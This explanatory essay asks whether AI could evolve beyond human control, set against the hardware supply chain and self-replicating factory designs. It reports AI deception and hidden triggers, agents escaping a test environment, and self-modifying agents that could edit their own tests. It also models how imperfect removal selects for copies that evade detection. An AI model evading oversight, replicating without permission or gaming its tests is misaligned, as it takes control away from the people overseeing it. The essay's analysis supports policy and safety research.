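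This works for traits on which selectors disagree. But some traits, such as running on a cheap computer or making a good first impression, help a model spread regardless of what its users want. Those traits could accumulate across the population of models without anyone intending it. Darwin called the equivalent among farmers "unconscious selection" and treated it as intermediate between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Selection by a market with many selectors is probably intermediate too.

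#### Selection for intelligence

People bred cows for milk and sugar beet for sugar, and neither trait helps the organism escape. AI developers select for intelligence, which Müller and colleagues consider the advantage that keeps people in control. Boudry replies that after decades of human selection for greater ability, the best chess computers far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control.

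Chess is a poor test of this because skill at chess gives a program no way of affecting its operators. Skill at programming does help an agent break into computers and install copies, as the replication experiments found. Boudry's broader point still holds, because selecting for intelligence would make an escape attempt more likely to succeed, but something else would have to cause the attempt.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues added that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A simple calculation supports this. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If people then used it a billion times a day, it could fail 300,000 times a day. Boudry accepts that there is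 a risk but says breeders have always judged animals by their outward traits. That is true, but one badly behaved animal can do less harm than a fault in a widely used AI system.

#### Deception and what training selects

Müller and colleagues argue that AI systems can already deceive people skilfully, and that hidden triggers for bad behaviour can persist through ordinary safety measures. Boudry considers this only the appearance of deception. Language models learn from text by people, who lie, so a model placed in a story about a rogue AI produces what a rogue AI would say. In biology, by contrast, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth does not know that its wings mimic something dangerous, but the genes for those wings spread because the mimicry works. Boudry says that a language model in use does not benefit from deception in this way, because its future copies do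 not depend on whether it fools anyone.

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) compares what selection acts on in nature and in AI development. In nature it acts on whole organisms, and an organism that dies before reproducing leaves no descendants. In AI development, training acts on a model's parameters, repeatedly adjusting them to reduce its errors at a task. Researchers also choose among designs, training procedures and datasets based on the models that result. Neither process rewards a system for continuing to exist. Drexler concludes that training does not produce a drive to survive by default, although a model can learn to imitate one from human writing.

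Selection continues after training. A developer may train several candidate models, release the one that does best in tests, and later retire it if customers leave. Those decisions apply to whole systems. If one candidate scores higher because it hides its mistakes, the developer will make more copies of it, even if it has no desire to survive. Hendrycks similarly lists "only appearing useful" among the traits that could help an AI spread.

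The feedback is still much weaker than in nature. Developers have gone through few rounds of release, and Boudry points out that they retrain models they catch deceiving people. He and Friederich say that a genuinely Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without triggering an effective response.

Drexler does not think selection for human approval is safe either, because it could produce systems that give people what they seem to want while damaging their judgement, as social media algorithms have done by maximising engagement. He also concedes in a footnote that economic pressure on AI or corporate entities could produce self-preserving behaviour. In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that deception gives AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. They are right about the danger, but Boudry and Friederich never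 claimed that evolution was its only source.

#### How near the danger is

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry called the comparison overblown, because the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had spread between wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while people have always controlled AI's reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied that he had misread them. They meant that scientists knew before 2020 the routes by which new diseases reach people, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all of them.

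A reader of Boudry's second essay pointed to an incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The incident makes it hard to describe today's AI as fully under control. But no one has reported that the agents left behind copies that kept reproducing, so as far as anyone knows, it did not start feral evolution. Another reader noted that feral dogs still behave much like pets because they descend from animals that people bred. Feral AI would likewise start with the traits its developers gave it, but how long it kept them would depend on what helped it spread.

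The trio also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Experts consider a range of outcomes possible, including the collapse of society, and the trio want policy to address the worst of them. Boudry thinks the principle tends to leave out the harm that caution can do. When several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, they left people exposed to a disease that caused far more clots. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, and he supports the trio's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He and the trio still disagree about how soon such a ban will be needed.

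### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Two computer systems help test the difference between blind selection and breeding. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray created more than 30 years ago, short programs copied themselves inside a closed computer, competed for memory and processing time, and changed through random errors. Ray did not specify what a good program should do, so a program succeeded only by leaving copies.

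According to The Brighter Side of News, parasites evolved that left out the instructions for copying and used those of their neighbours. A shorter program takes less time to copy, so a parasite half the length of its host could make up to twice as many copies in the same processing time, provided hosts were nearby. Hosts then became resistant, and "hyperparasites" evolved that exploited the parasites. Later, cooperative programs emerged, and cheats invaded them.

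All this took very little intelligence, which supports the claim that blind selection can produce selfish behaviour in simple software. It also shows that selection can favour losing an ability if something nearby supplies it. An AI that spread in the wild might likewise become smaller and less capable, because more computers could run a smaller version.

Blind selection does not always lead to an arms race, however. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, a study published in October 2026, describes grids of cells controlled by small neural networks, with no set objective. In one run with limited resources, cells kept dying and new ones replaced them, which preserved a variety of lineages over a thousand generations. In another run, without the same limit, the cells filled the grid, after which few died or formed and the population settled into stable colonies.

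*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a very different system, in which coding agents rewrite themselves:

1. A program keeps an archive of agents. Each agent consists of code that uses a language model to solve programming tasks.
2. The program picks a parent from the archive.
3. The parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts standard tests, including SWE-bench, which asks it to fix bugs in software.
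5. The program adds the agent to the archive if it meets the requirements, and discards it otherwise.

The agents supply the variation, and no person has to approve each new agent. But people chose the tests and wrote the rules for picking parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents cannot change those rules. Müller and colleagues regard such systems as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees and quotes Claude's remark that the system is to Tierra "as a corn breeder is to a Petri dish" of bacteria under antibiotic pressure.

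He is right about this system. A program in Tierra succeeded just by leaving copies of itself, whereas an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine earns descendants by doing something else that people value. Automation has taken over the breeder's daily work, but people still choose the goal.

Later systems automate more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Cattle breeders similarly judge a bull by its daughters' milk. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and another system, Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. This gives people less say over how variants arise, but it need not change what counts as success, as long as the agents cannot edit the tests.

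If an AI could edit the tests that decide which systems are copied, it would become the breeder. Boudry and Friederich expect that a very advanced AI would plan its own evolution, and they argue that this selection would be no more blind than selection by people. It may be deliberate, but people would no longer control it, so neither "domesticated" nor "feral" describes this case well.

### Whether imperfect control selects for escape

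Müller and colleagues warn that any human control over AI's reproduction short of 100% selects for AI that can evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They conclude that this control must be "absolute and complete".

Searching for and removing unauthorised copies can strongly favour variants that evade detection. Suppose that each round of searches removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of an evasive variant. One in a hundred ordinary copies survives, compared with one in ten evasive copies, so the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies rises tenfold each round.

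Whether the population grows is a separate question. If each survivor leaves R copies for the next round, the number of ordinary copies changes by a factor of 0.01 × R and the number of evasive copies by 0.1 × R. Starting with a million ordinary copies and a thousand evasive ones gives these results:

| Round | Ordinary, R = 5 | Evasive, R = 5 | Ordinary, R = 20 | Evasive, R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
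| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 500 | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 125 | 125 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 16 | 64 | 64,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1,024,000 |

At either rate, evasive copies make up half the population after three rounds and almost all of it soon afterwards. But when R is 5, they are dying out even as their share grows. Control drives any variant to extinction if it removes more than 1 − 1/R of the variant's copies in each round, which is 80% when R is 5 and 95% when R is 20.

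The calculation leaves out new variants. Suppose one new copy in a million is a variant that defenders catch only half the time. With R at 5, this variant would multiply by 2.5 each round. The shrinking population in the table makes about 53,600 more copies before it disappears, so there is about a 5% chance that such a variant arises in time. If the defenders waited until there were a hundred times as many copies, they should expect about five such variants, and at least one would almost certainly appear. Acting early therefore matters more than we would conclude from the rates alone. An agent that could work out why its copies were disappearing might not need to wait for a random mutation.

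Bacteria have evolved resistance to many antibiotics, but vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching every person on Earth. Boudry notes that smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated, and he expects that feral AI would also be very hard to eradicate.

He thinks the most likely result is a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which defenders also improve and neither side wins permanently. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Humans did wipe out many large animals, which he attributes to humans' much greater intelligence, but he expects defenders to have well-behaved AI on their side against feral AI. That expectation is reasonable only if the defenders' AI is at least roughly as capable as the feral AI and people can trust it.

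### Five properties of a system that can evolve

Rana and Singh argued in July 2026 that regulators could not apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems without something more measurable. They proposed asking whether an AI model and the software around it together have five properties. Here they are for an ordinary chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, and for the Darwin Gödel Machine:

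| Property | Hosted chatbot | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Creates new copies or instances by itself | No; the developer's software starts them | Yes, within the experiment |
| Passes on changes to prompts, memory, tools or code | Partly; it may remember a user, but other users' chats do not normally inherit this | Yes, through the code in its archive |
| Has a way of producing variation | Mostly the developer's retraining | Yes; agents rewrite their own code |
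| Faces selection pressures | Yes, from tests, customers and competitors | Yes, from programming tests |
| Can act on its surroundings | Often, through web browsing and other tools | Yes, but inside a restricted environment |

The chatbot is part of an evolving line of products, but its developer carries out most of the evolutionary steps. The Darwin Gödel Machine has its own complete evolutionary loop, so by this measure it is far more evolvable.

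The list alone does not show how dangerous a system is. Rana and Singh count benchmarks, market performance, survival and evasion alike as sources of selection, although the differences between these are central to the dispute between Boudry and his opponents. If agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine were copied for avoiding deletion, the answers in the table would hardly change, but the machine would be much more like Tierra. Regulators would therefore also need to ask who sets the criteria and whether the system can alter them. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but do not say where to set them for each property.

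### Limits on replication and records of descent

More concretely, they propose that before releasing a powerful agent, developers ensure that it cannot acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would run it in a restricted environment, keep independent logs of its riskier actions, and test whether it still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. Müller and colleagues similarly want a person to approve any step an AI takes to deploy or host itself. They also propose routine tests that penalize deception, so that deceptive variants are copied less often.

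Both groups would treat changes to AI systems as a kind of genetic material, which is why Rana and Singh want developers to record each system's ancestry. If somebody found a hidden trigger in one adapter, the records would identify every system that had inherited it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive could provide such records for its own agents, and a company could keep them for the models on its servers. The records would be much less complete for open-weight models, because people can alter and share them without telling anyone.

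Limits on replication have a similar gap. Cloud companies can refuse to rent computers to an agent that cannot prove who its owner is, and this check stopped every model that AISI tested. But it does not stop an agent from using a computer that it has broken into or that someone has willingly provided.

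## What people supply: chips, power, repair and money

An AI agent that breaks into a server gets a machine that people built and that other people keep running. Richards and colleagues named the industries behind such machines, from mining to cable-laying. The life of a single accelerator, a processor designed for the calculations AI needs, illustrates the work people do in these industries. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU).

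### From quartz to processor

The silicon in a GPU starts as quartz. Miners dig it up, and furnace workers heat it with carbon to about 2,000°C, which gives silicon that is roughly 99% pure. Electronics need far purer silicon, so chemical plants turn the furnace silicon into a gas, distil the gas and deposit solid silicon from it. Other companies melt this purified silicon, pull it slowly into a large crystal and saw the crystal into wafers, the thin discs on which factories make chips. Chips also need copper, tungsten and small amounts of many other elements, some of which come from very few countries. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists restrictions on raw materials, including China's export controls on certain minerals, among the risks to the company's business.

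The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. It is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. ASML had more than 44,000 employees in 2025, over 16,000 of them in research and development, yet about 80% of its materials and parts came from other companies. About 900 suppliers provided parts for its products, and about 4,200 more provided everything else.

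ASML could not easily replace some of its suppliers. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is its only source of lenses and mirrors. ASML warns that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if Zeiss stopped production for long. New machines also take a long time to develop and deliver. The latest EUV generation took almost ten years to develop, and at the end of 2025 ASML had €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, equal to about 14 months of its sales.

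The machines go to chip factories, or fabs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, following its customers' designs. Its annual report for 2025 lists 90,557 employees: 44,690 engineers and other professionals, 24,917 technicians, 11,368 assistant engineers and clerical staff, and 9,582 managers. Technicians are about a quarter of the total, which suggests that much of the human work in a modern fab is planning and solving problems. These skills take time to acquire. The average employee had been with TSMC for nearly nine years and spent 90 hours in training in 2025.

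TSMC buys its wafers, chemicals, gases, lithographic materials and polishing supplies, and lists five major suppliers of each by code letter. Two suppliers account for 45% of its procurement. Its four largest fabs are in Taiwan, although it has newer sites in Arizona, Kumamoto (Japan) and Dresden (Germany).

A large model also needs fast memory next to the processor. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked chips, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC mounts the processor and memory stacks together in a process called advanced packaging, and is adding capacity for this in Chiayi and Tainan, also in Taiwan.

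The head counts are a poor measure of the labour that goes into AI. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, including chips for phones, cars and cameras, so many of its staff were not working on AI. But the figures also leave out its suppliers' staff. A company that made only accelerators could manage with fewer people, but it would still need most of the same machines, materials and skills.

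### Servers, buildings and electricity

Electronics companies put the finished GPUs into servers, along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and cooling equipment. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 such servers, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which five companies monitored together. The servers still needed work after they were installed. While engineers were training a model with 102 billion parameters, a problem with loading data made the system take more than eight hours to start. A storage bottleneck that had not shown up in tests with two to four servers also appeared with 60. The companies needed one another's measurements to find the cause.

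Builders, electricians and pipefitters must first construct the data centre. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke estimates that land, power, cooling and similar costs make up 30–50% of spending on a data centre, and servers make up the rest.

A GPU turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a data centre that draws more power also needs more cooling. Power-station workers, grid controllers and line crews keep the electricity flowing, and the data centre's engineers look after the pumps, fans and chillers. Making chips also takes a lot of power. Focus Taiwan reported in 2026 that TSMC uses nearly 10% of Taiwan's electricity.

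### How often the hardware fails

The best-known failure figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs and published the results in 2024. According to a summary by Lockwood, training stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for updates or changes to the training. Of the other 419, faulty GPUs caused 148, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35.

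The run therefore had an unplanned stop about every three hours, or one for every 50,700 hours of GPU time. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, say that Meta had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. But that rate would mean 466 failures in 54 days, so it apparently includes the planned stops and the software bugs. Larger clusters stop more often. Epoch AI calculates in *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* that if each GPU fails once in 50,000 hours, a cluster of 100,000 will have a failure every 30 minutes.

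Most of these failures do not destroy a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* used Meta's figures to estimate that about 9% of GPUs fail each year. The estimate divides the 220 stops caused by GPUs and their memory by 16,384 GPUs, then scales the result from 54 days to a year. It counts GPUs that worked again after a restart the same as GPUs that had to be discarded.

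Estimates of the share of failures that a restart can fix vary widely. *Leto* (2026), which presents a method for resuming training on the same machines, cites 22.7% for 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and 73% for a cluster of 256 GPUs. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports on a year of running 128 older V100 GPUs. Restarting software or a server resolved 50 of the 58 incidents, and the operators replaced only eight devices: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU.

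Converting the counts to a common scale shows how much depends on the definition of failure:

| What the figure counts | Number | Per 100 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned stops, Llama 3 | 419 in 54 days | 17 |
| Stops due to GPUs or their memory, Llama 3 | 220 in 54 days | 9 |
| Failure events, Lablup | 17 in 55 days | 22 |
| All incidents, *DumpsterCluster* | 58 in a year | 45 |
| Devices replaced, *DumpsterCluster* | 8 in a year | 6 |
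| GPUs replaced, *DumpsterCluster* | 1 in a year | 0.8 |

The last figure is based on a single GPU failure, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 4% a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites higher hardware failure rates at IBM of 2–5% a month, or about 22–46% over a year, with many cases needing repair by the vendor.

Finding a fault can take longer than fixing it. Wan and colleagues recorded about 55,000 incidents in three months of training at ByteDance, and the symptoms often had several possible causes. Of 62 cases in which a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to, 41 came from engineers' code and 21 from the infrastructure. Engineers needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one frozen job. In another case, it took more than eight hours of tests to identify GPUs that were giving wrong answers without reporting an error. Software now handles much of this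 work, and with it ByteDance kept one job on 9,600 GPUs productive 97% of the time over three months. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google uses AI to diagnose faulty machines.

The network also needs maintenance. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month. Combined with switch failures, that is enough to crash a large training job once or twice a month.

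Some faults persist until an engineer deals with them. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs, over 855 days. Its GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time on average. But one memory error continued for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it, so nobody reset the GPU.

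### How long an unattended data centre would run

In his essay on the blog Economics from the Top Down, Fix asked how long ChatGPT's intelligence would last if people stopped repairing its server farm and cut the power. His answer was "a few seconds at best". That is right if both the grid and the backup supply are disconnected, and the servers may stop even sooner. But they would stop that quickly mainly because of the power cut. If people left without switching anything off, the servers would keep running for a while.

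Nobody has tried this with a large data centre, so the durations below are rough estimates based on how such equipment usually works. Only the figure for chips comes from failure data.

| Part | How long it lasts without people | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Hours to two weeks | A fault that nobody clears, or power stations running out of fuel |
| Backup batteries | 5–15 minutes after the grid fails | They run down |
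| Diesel generators | One to four days after the grid fails | Their tanks run dry |
| Cooling | Minutes without power; weeks or months with it | A failed pump, a blocked filter or a lack of water |
| Chips | Half last about seven years | Defects and wear |

Without people, the power grid would probably fail first. Power would not go out immediately, because automatic controls match supply to demand from second to second. But coal-fired stations need deliveries of coal, nuclear reactors shut themselves down when a reading is outside the safe range, and storms bring down power lines. Each loss makes the next more likely if no one is there to restart anything. Hydroelectric stations could probably run longest.

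Batteries would then power the servers for the few minutes it takes to start the generators. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre of diesel for each kilowatt-hour, so a data centre drawing 100 megawatts would need 25,000 litres an hour, or 1.2 million litres for two days. After that, someone would have to drive a tanker carrying 30,000 litres to the site about every 72 minutes.

Cooling depends on the same electricity and fails quickly without it. Suppose a rack of servers produces 120 kilowatts of heat and its share of the cooling system holds 200 litres of water. If the chillers stop, the rack heats that water by 1°C every seven seconds, or by 30°C in three and a half minutes. The GPUs would slow down and then switch themselves off to avoid damage. Data centres therefore connect their cooling to the backup supply too.

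If people merely abandoned a data centre, the grid and the generators together would keep it running for between one day and two and a half weeks. Fix's estimate is therefore far too short, but he is still right that the data centre would stop. A few weeks is much too little time to build a chip factory.

#### If the power stayed on

A data centre next to its own hydroelectric dam might avoid the fuel problem, but it could still fail in other ways. The supercomputer Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, or one every 107 days on average, and engineers had to restart it each time. Two outages were for maintenance, one happened because a tornado disturbed the power supply, and five came from the network or the file system. None came from the GPUs. If an unattended site had outages at the same rate, its chance of getting through a year without one would be about 3%. If we exclude the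 two maintenance outages, because nobody would be there to do the work, the chance rises to about 8%.

The chips themselves would last much longer. If 9% of those still working fail each year, the share left after t years is

share working = 0.91ᵗ

If 9% of the working chips fail each year, 75% are left after three years, 52% after seven, 39% after ten and 15% after twenty. Half are left after ln 0.5 / ln 0.91, or about 7.4 years. The loss after three years is 25%, not the 27% that Tom's Hardware got by multiplying 9% by three, because chips that have already failed cannot fail again.

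Evidence from older machines suggests that 9% may be too high. Goedecke cites a study of Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Among its best-cooled GPUs, more than 90% still worked after six years, which implies a loss of less than 2% a year. In warmer positions in the same cages, just over 60% did, a loss of about 8% a year. But newer GPUs draw more power, and the failure rate may not stay constant for decades, because equipment often fails faster as it ages.

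A large model may also stop running long before half the chips fail. If it needs all eight GPUs in a server, the chance that the server can still run it after a year is 0.91⁸, or 47%. Software could move the model to a server with eight working GPUs or split it differently among the remaining ones, but it could not move a working GPU from one server to another. Training runs are even more fragile. Llama 3's would have stopped within hours if no person or program had restarted it.

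If the servers lost power, the model would stop running, but its weights would remain on the hard disks, which can usually keep files for years without power. A bacterial spore can also lie dormant, but it starts growing by itself when conditions improve, whereas the model could not run again until somebody repaired the power supply and started the server.

### Money, customers and permission

Owners also replace GPUs that still work. Goedecke cites Nvidia's B100, which reportedly draws twice as much power as the older A100 but does five times as much work. A company with a limited electricity supply can therefore get two and a half times as much work by replacing its A100s with B100s. If money were short, it might keep the A100s. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, and Google has reported using some of its own accelerators for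 eight years. The popular claim that GPUs last three years at most comes from an anonymous interview.

Investors and customers pay for every stage described so far. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was NT$3.8 trillion, 36% of it from two customers. ASML's two largest customers provided 38% of its sales. This makes the supply chain vulnerable to a few companies' spending decisions, even if every factory is working. ASML's unfilled orders at the end of 2025 are part of chipmakers' capital spending for 2026 and beyond, and ASML expected the AI boom to keep chipmakers adding capacity. TSMC planned to spend about 7% of its 2026 revenue on research and development.

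These companies also need permission. ASML needs export licences for its EUV machines and some older types, and it does not control who gets them. China's share of its sales fell from 36.1% in 2024 to 29.1% in 2025, though restrictions may not be the only reason. ASML and its suppliers need building permits to expand, which can delay new capacity. They also rely on many ordinary contracts, such as those for land, electricity and parts. Courts can enforce these contracts, but an AI system that had escaped its owner would have no legal standing to sign one.

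Finally, somebody has to decide to train the next model and pay for it. Fifty-four days of training Llama 3 used about 21 million GPU hours, and Epoch AI projected that training a leading model would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. People also keep making decisions after training starts. In one ten-day period at ByteDance, failures and engineers' interruptions split training on 1,000 GPUs into 28 separate runs. Across the company, 17% of recorded incidents were cases where people deliberately stopped training to change the code or data.

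### The biological functions that people replace

Each of these inputs does a job that living things do for themselves, or that their environment does for them:

| What people supply | Biological function | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and cooling | Metabolism | Cells extract usable energy from food themselves; data centres receive electricity ready-made |
| Diagnosis, resets and spare parts | Repair | The knowledge and tools for repair are outside the system |
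| Mining, chipmaking, assembly and construction | Growth and reproduction | New chips do not inherit traits from the chips they replace |
| Training a successor | Reproduction and variation | A company can change almost everything at once, or decide not to have a successor |
| Investment and customers | Selection, and part of metabolism | Investors choose before a system exists, on the basis of what they expect it to do |
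| Contracts and legal permission | No close equivalent | A government can ban a whole type of system |

Repair is the closest match. Technicians replace dead GPUs roughly as cell division replaces dead skin cells, so the data centre, like the skin, outlasts its parts. But a skin cell contains the instructions for making another, while neither a GPU nor the weights of the model running on it contain instructions for making a GPU, even if the model has learned a good deal about chipmaking.

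Reproduction fits less well because copying a model's weights is separate from making the hardware it runs on. Making that hardware takes months and involves companies that may never have seen the model.

A model that attracts more customers earns its developer the money for both electricity and extra copies, much as an animal that finds more food can usually raise more young. Unlike food, money can buy any of the other inputs. An AI system that controlled enough of it could pay willing sellers for power, repairs and chips. It would then depend on human labour as much as before, but much less on its developer's decisions.

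Legal permission is the hardest to match to reproduction, mutation or selection. A legislature can forbid a variant before anyone builds it and later reverse the ban, whereas natural selection can remove a variant only after it has appeared and done badly.

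## How much of itself an automated industry could make

An industry that did without people would have to make its own machines, including the machines that make other machines. John von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* explained how a machine could do this in principle. The book came out in 1966, after his death, and includes lectures he gave in 1949, before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

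Von Neumann concluded that a machine above a certain size, which he guessed was millions of parts, could build others at least as complicated as itself. Below that size, each generation would be simpler than the last. He was trying to explain why a machine tool is usually more complicated than the things it makes, while living things have offspring as complicated as themselves and, over long periods, more complicated descendants.

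### Von Neumann's machine

The machine floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts, such as girders, "muscles" that contract, and units that weld or cut. It consists of:

- a constructor (A), which reads a description and builds whatever it describes, using up the description in the process
- a copier (B), which copies a description without acting on it
- a controller (C), which switches A and B on at the right times
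- a description of A, B and C, in a code like that on a punched tape.

It reproduces as follows:

1. C starts B, which turns the description into three copies.
2. C starts A, which uses up one copy in building a new A, B and C.
3. C attaches the second copy to the new machine and cuts the machine loose.
4. The parent keeps the third copy and can begin again.

In von Neumann's own version, B made only two copies of the description, so the parent passed its last one to its offspring and could not reproduce again. The line would have continued, but only one machine at a time could have reproduced. His editor, Arthur Burks, pointed out that making a third copy solves this.

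Part A of the machine follows the description as instructions, and part B copies it without interpreting it. The description therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

Von Neumann then added a component D, which does something unrelated to reproduction. The effect of a random change depends on where it happens:

| Change | Effect on the machine itself | Effect on its offspring |
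|---|---|---|
| Damage to A, B or C | It usually can't reproduce properly | Its line ends, unless it already has offspring |
| Error in the description of A, B or C | None | They are usually sterile |
| Damage to D | D works differently or not at all | None, because A builds their D from the description |
| Error in the description of D | None | They have a changed D and pass it on |

Only the last kind of change can accumulate over generations, which would allow a line of these machines to evolve. In the replication experiments, AI agents did the work of B and C by copying files and managing the process. Human industry did the work of A, and the files did not describe the computers they ran on.

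*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* argues that physical reproduction is irrelevant to a language model, which it treats as a purely symbolic machine. Physical reproduction may be irrelevant to self-improvement, but the model still runs on processors that wear out.

Von Neumann assumed that his machine would find its parts ready-made, and he ignored where its energy came from. He admitted that this had "thrown half of the problom out the window", and perhaps the more important half. Engineers who have studied how a machine could supply its own parts and energy call this the problem of closure.

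### Three ways to measure closure

A production system's material closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it makes for itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets a strict standard for full closure, requiring a factory to make all its components and all the tools needed to make them.

A single percentage for how much of itself an industry makes can be misleading. Suppose a factory builds 100 kg robots from 1,000 kinds of part, and makes everything except the electronics, which weigh 1 kg and include 200 kinds of part. The factory makes 99% of each robot by mass, but only 80% of the kinds of part. If a kilogram of electronics takes 100 times as much energy to make as a kilogram of anything else, the factory's share is only about 50% when measured by the energy needed to make the parts.

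| Measure | What the factory makes itself | Closure |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 99 of 100 kg | 99% |
| Kinds of part | 800 of 1,000 | 80% |
| Energy used in manufacture | 99 of 199 units | About 50% |

The numbers are invented, but real electronics are also light, varied and energy-intensive to make. The factory cannot finish a robot without electronics, however many frames it has. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) makes the same point about human settlements in space, where spare structural material cannot replace a missing sensor.

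A factory also needs power to make its own equipment. In Turyshev's example of a settlement with 1,000 residents, making equipment locally increases closure by mass but raises average electricity demand by 65%, from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts.

### NASA's lunar factory

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes a factory, designed in 1980, that would build copies of itself on the Moon. In this 100-tonne "seed", robots would mine the soil, a chemical plant would extract the elements, and other machines would turn them into parts and assemble them. Solar cells would supply the power, estimated at 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy, so the number of factories could double annually. With the first year spent on setup, there would be 512 factories after ten working years.

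The team divided closure into matter, energy and information. Information closure means the factory controls all its own processes. If engineers on Earth steered the robots by radio, the factory could have full matter closure and still depend on people.

The team also warned that filling one gap may create others. A missing part requires a new machine, which may contain parts that the factory cannot make either. Suppose a factory starts with a list of n kinds of part and each kind adds, on average, r new kinds to the list. The final length is

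n / (1 − r)

A list that starts with 1,000 kinds grows to 2,000 if r is 0.5 and to 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, it grows without end. NASA's team thought that r must be below 1 for industry as a whole, because the machines that make all other machines are only some of the machines in existence.

#### Elements are easier than parts

The study's most detailed closure figures concern chemical elements. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on it, calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get every element it needed. The answer depended heavily on what the factory was made of:

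| Assumed composition | Number of elements | Soil per kg of product, for 100% closure |
|---|---|---|
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |
| A simplified mix based on US consumption | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| A fuller mix based on US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In every case, the factory could get more than 90% of the required mass from only 2–14 kg of soil. Nearly all the digging is for the rare elements. Freitas and Zachary therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest from Earth.

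These figures show only whether the ingredients are available, which is much easier to establish than whether a factory can make the parts. Silicon makes up about 20% of the soil in the study, but a factory with plenty of silicon may still be unable to make a processor.

The team had only a rough argument that the seed could make its own parts. An appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. To replace them all in a year, a casting robot would have to prepare a mould about every 30 seconds. Fully demonstrating parts closure would probably have taken tens of thousands of hours of work, so the team instead argued that machines consist mostly of familiar parts, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes, which simple methods can make.

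The design did not rely on importing microchips, because the seed would include its own electronics plant, weighing 7 tonnes and drawing about 20 kilowatts. Those figures were rough estimates for the technology of 1980, and just one of the ASML EUV machines now used to make the most advanced chips weighs more than the entire seed.

NASA also cites closure figures of 90–96%, but these came from earlier studies of space factories that did not reproduce. The missing 4–10% was what engineers call "vitamin parts", which might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. NASA's team included the chips that the earlier studies left out, but did not show in detail how the factory would make them.

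The team concluded that full closure was possible in principle, though partial closure might be more practical at first. Freitas and Merkle quote a description of the idea as having "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters".

### Designs that begin with partial closure

Later engineers have mostly proposed starting with imports and reducing them over time. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2012) describes machines that at first cannot fully reproduce and that people operate remotely. The machines gradually take over more of the manufacturing and control until they need no help. In a simple model, this required as little as 12 tonnes of equipment, far less than NASA's seed, landed on the Moon over about 20 years.

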